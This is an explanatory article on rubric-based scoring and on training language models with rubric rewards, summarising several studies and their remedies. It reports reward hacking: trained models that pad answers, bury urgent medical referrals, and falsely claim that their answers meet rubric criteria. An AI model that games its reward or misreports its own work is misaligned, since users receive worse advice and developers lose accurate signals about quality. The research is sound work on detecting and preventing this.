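Even a good list of questions may miss part of the impression a summary gives. The health plan summary was titled "A Smart Choice for Your Family" and ended by urging the family to enroll today. Both lines are obviously persuasive, but neither restates any of the six facts, so under the researchers' rules neither should affect any of the five scores. The scores also measure only the change from a model's own neutral summary, so a slant that appears in both versions, such as always putting benefits first, will not show up.

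A correct answer about a part doesn't always influence the final verdict. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six language models true information that didn't apply to the question, much as an adult dose doesn't apply to a child. The information often led them to a wrong answer, even when they had separately judged it out of scope. People may do better, but a human evaluator could also tick "wording is slanted" and still form the impression the wording was meant to create.

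As a precaution, the evaluator can write down what she believes after reading the output, then check that belief like any other claim. At the clinic, she might write "A positive result will usually be right" and realize that none of the four statements supports it. She could also ask an AI model for the strongest accurate case against buying the test. The answer might well mention the false-positive rate and how rare the disease is, so she would know what to look up.

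## Training a model on part-by-part scores

A rubric that leaves something out scores some outputs higher than they deserve. An evaluator who uses the scores only to judge those outputs makes a few mistakes, but a model trained on the scores learns to write more outputs that are overrated in the same way.

Developers use rubrics in training because many tasks have no answer key. A program can test a piece of code by running it, but it can't test whether medical advice is good. With a rubric, a machine judge can score the advice, and the developer can see which criteria earned points.

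The usual reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets:

reward = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The model typically writes 8 or 16 answers to the same question, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

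Suppose a rubric for the clinic memo has ten equally weighted criteria, and one of them requires a correct explanation of what a positive result means. One draft gets this right and meets five other criteria, for a reward of 60%. Another skips the explanation but meets seven easier criteria, such as mentioning the price and the nearby clinics, and gets 70%. Training favors the second draft. Unless some criterion covers padding and false statements, the model can also add those without lowering its reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the developer wanted.

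### Weak and strong judges

A model can earn undeserved points because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three models more capable than either judge (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers against the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training.

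Before training, GPT-4o-mini matched this panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B matched on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The table shows what share of these, by weight, the whole panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
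| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the new credit late in training was wrong. These figures are conservative, because a credit counted as correct if even one panel member approved it. Two larger models trained on the medical questions showed a similar increase. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge improved until step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, although its training reward kept rising.

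Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In roughly a third of these mistakes, the judge gave full credit when the answer met only part of a requirement. In another third, it credited something the answer only implied, or a recommendation without the required reason. In the rest, it accepted something on a related topic.

A model can also claim to have done work that it hasn't. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed its answers met the rubric even when the required derivation was missing. By step 600, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of questions, so their scores no longer distinguished them. The researchers regraded such answers by making the judge quote supporting text. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the problem by planting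 known biases in the reward, which makes it possible to find the step at which a model starts to exploit them.

### Higher scores for worse answers

A better judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to 500 questions from the original model and from the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge. When the panel of three judges used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model on 78.4%.

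Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length. Rubrics can easily end up weighted this way, since an author can list the facts that belong in an answer but not all the ways it could mislead.

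The comparison has some weaknesses. The judges without the rubric still had instructions that named five qualities and told them to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. A longer answer can contain more mistakes even if the same share of its claims is wrong. Answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to have more wrong claims but not a higher error rate, so some of the drop in factual correctness may be due to length. The comparison also used only one training run per version.

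Still, the drop was smaller where the rubrics were more balanced. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted material, and on its questions the same model's overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. (The questions differ too, so the rubrics may not be the whole reason.)

### Advice that gets buried

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), a clinical study, found an even larger gap after training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. On HealthBench, the model's coverage score, based on criteria specific to each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness score, based on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

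One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

The researchers could see this incentive before training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recalculated the reward. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing the answer.

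They also had two machine judges compare the answers without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the original model, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Conversation | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Rubric training apparently made the writing much better, and the researchers don't know why the problem didn't affect writing. In science, the two judges came to opposite conclusions, so a developer who used only one would have been confident in whichever conclusion it gave. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek seems to have given more weight to completeness.

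### Changing how the criteria combine

The clinical study blames the weighted sum, because it lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points elsewhere. To test this, the researchers changed the reward in several ways. The main results for the medical model are:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
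| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria counted triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| The same, plus a criterion for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Shorter answers and heavier weights barely helped. Grouping criteria helped more, even though their wording stayed the same. Suppose a group of three criteria earns points only when the model meets all three, and the model meets each of the first two half the time, independently. Meeting the third then earns the group's points only a quarter of the time, whereas in a weighted sum it would always earn its own share. The model therefore gains little from meeting the easy criteria unless it also meets the hard ones.

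The paper's preferred method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description with a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care. In medicine, it did no better than a holistic judgment in which the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave one score from 1 to 10. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, while the single score recovered at most 3.2.

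None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. The reward in the last row came closest, but its added criterion is so similar to what the physicians' criteria measure that the researchers don't count it as part of their method.

Using rubrics to select training examples worked better. When the researchers trained the model to imitate existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, appropriateness rose to 66.3 and coverage was about as high as with ProRubric, but the model's score on a hard science test fell. The quality of those answers may explain much of the gain, but rubrics can evidently be used to select good examples when the model can't keep searching for easy ways to score points.

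### Dropping, balancing and repairing criteria

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum but made it harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single trick would always raise the score. They scored the results with the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the score from the stronger judge on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%.

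Dropping about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have given 67.5%, well above dropout's late average. But the developer needs a better judge to recognize the peak, and the one in this study cost 20 times as much.

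Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that takes fewer resources. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to write as if it had the rubric. In each of the four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

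The total score can also rise while scores on some criteria fall. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for chat answers into five qualities, including factual reliability and communication style. As the total rose, scores for communication style stagnated and scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily. The qualities that kept improving had far more weight in the rubrics.

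Their remedy compares each answer with the others to the same question on one quality at a time, then averages the results. For each quality, an answer gets

(its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation.

This gives every quality equal influence, however many criteria it has. Standardizing matters because averaging the raw scores for each quality worked worse than the ordinary rubric. The method reduced the decline in conciseness, and by the end of training the answers were 13% shorter than with the ordinary rubric.

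Developers can also repair a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms the flaw, and the rubric is revised to catch it. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France will pass an answer that also puts Paris in Asia. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1%. When a model described possible flaws without writing a bad answer, the figure was only 71.7%.

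Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The researchers call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, since they didn't measure how much the models exploited the rubrics during training. A model in training may also find exploits that the attacking model never tried.

### Holistic rewards

Adding a holistic reward may be the simplest fix. Xia and colleagues used a small model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. It gives each answer a single score, which may reflect qualities that no criterion mentions. They tested it on chat questions along with several other rewards, so the results are directly comparable:

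| Reward | Average score late in training |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 |
| Ordinary rubric | 67.4 |
| Rubric with about half the criteria dropped | 69.5 |
| Rubric balanced across five qualities | 72.5 |
| Holistic score alone | 77.1 |
| Ordinary rubric plus holistic score | 78.1 |
| Balanced rubric plus adjusted holistic score | 79.6 |

The adjustment in the last row removes whatever the rubric scores already predict, so that the model isn't rewarded twice for the same quality. Most of the improvement came from the holistic score, and the rubric added only 2.5 points.

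This test may favor holistic rewards because its machine judge compares whole answers. Xia and colleagues tried the combination only on chat because they had no suitable preference model for science or medicine.

Models have long exploited holistic rewards too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that models trained on learned reward scores also improve at first and then get worse while the reward keeps rising, according to Yang, Guo and colleagues. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* adds that such rewards tend to favor length and style. A rubric at least lets the developer look for the cause, as Xia and colleagues did when they found the decline in conciseness. Combining rubrics with holistic rewards seems sensible, but a model could still learn to exploit whatever both miss.

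### What human experts preferred

Nearly all the verdicts in these studies come from machine judges, some of which the researchers checked against people. In the clinical study, DeepSeek agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts. Both checks concerned verdicts on single criteria, so they don't show whether doctors would prefer the original model's answers as a whole.

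The human evidence in Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, is more favorable to rubrics. They trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had drawn from published papers. Then 25 machine learning experts compared its plans for 100 research goals with the original model's, and three experts judged each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgments and rated them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

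The experts' more detailed verdicts resemble the machine judges' complaints:

| Question | Judgments in favor of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would probably lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, without needless steps? | 36.4% |

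Goel and colleagues limited plans to 750 words and gave credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan met all seven general guidelines, such as having no overlooked flaws. They also used an early version of the model, because a stronger judge's scores had begun to diverge from the training judge's after about 120 steps. The result therefore shows that rubric training with these precautions can produce plans that experts prefer, but not whether experts would prefer the plans of a model trained for much longer.

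Their study also gives a reason to be cautious about the machine verdicts. A panel of three AI models compared the same plans under the experts' guidelines, and its agreement with the experts' consensus was only 0.30 after correcting for chance.

Having people do the scoring wouldn't necessarily remove the incentive to cover every criterion superficially. The experts who went through the rubrics were generally lenient and counted a criterion as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly.
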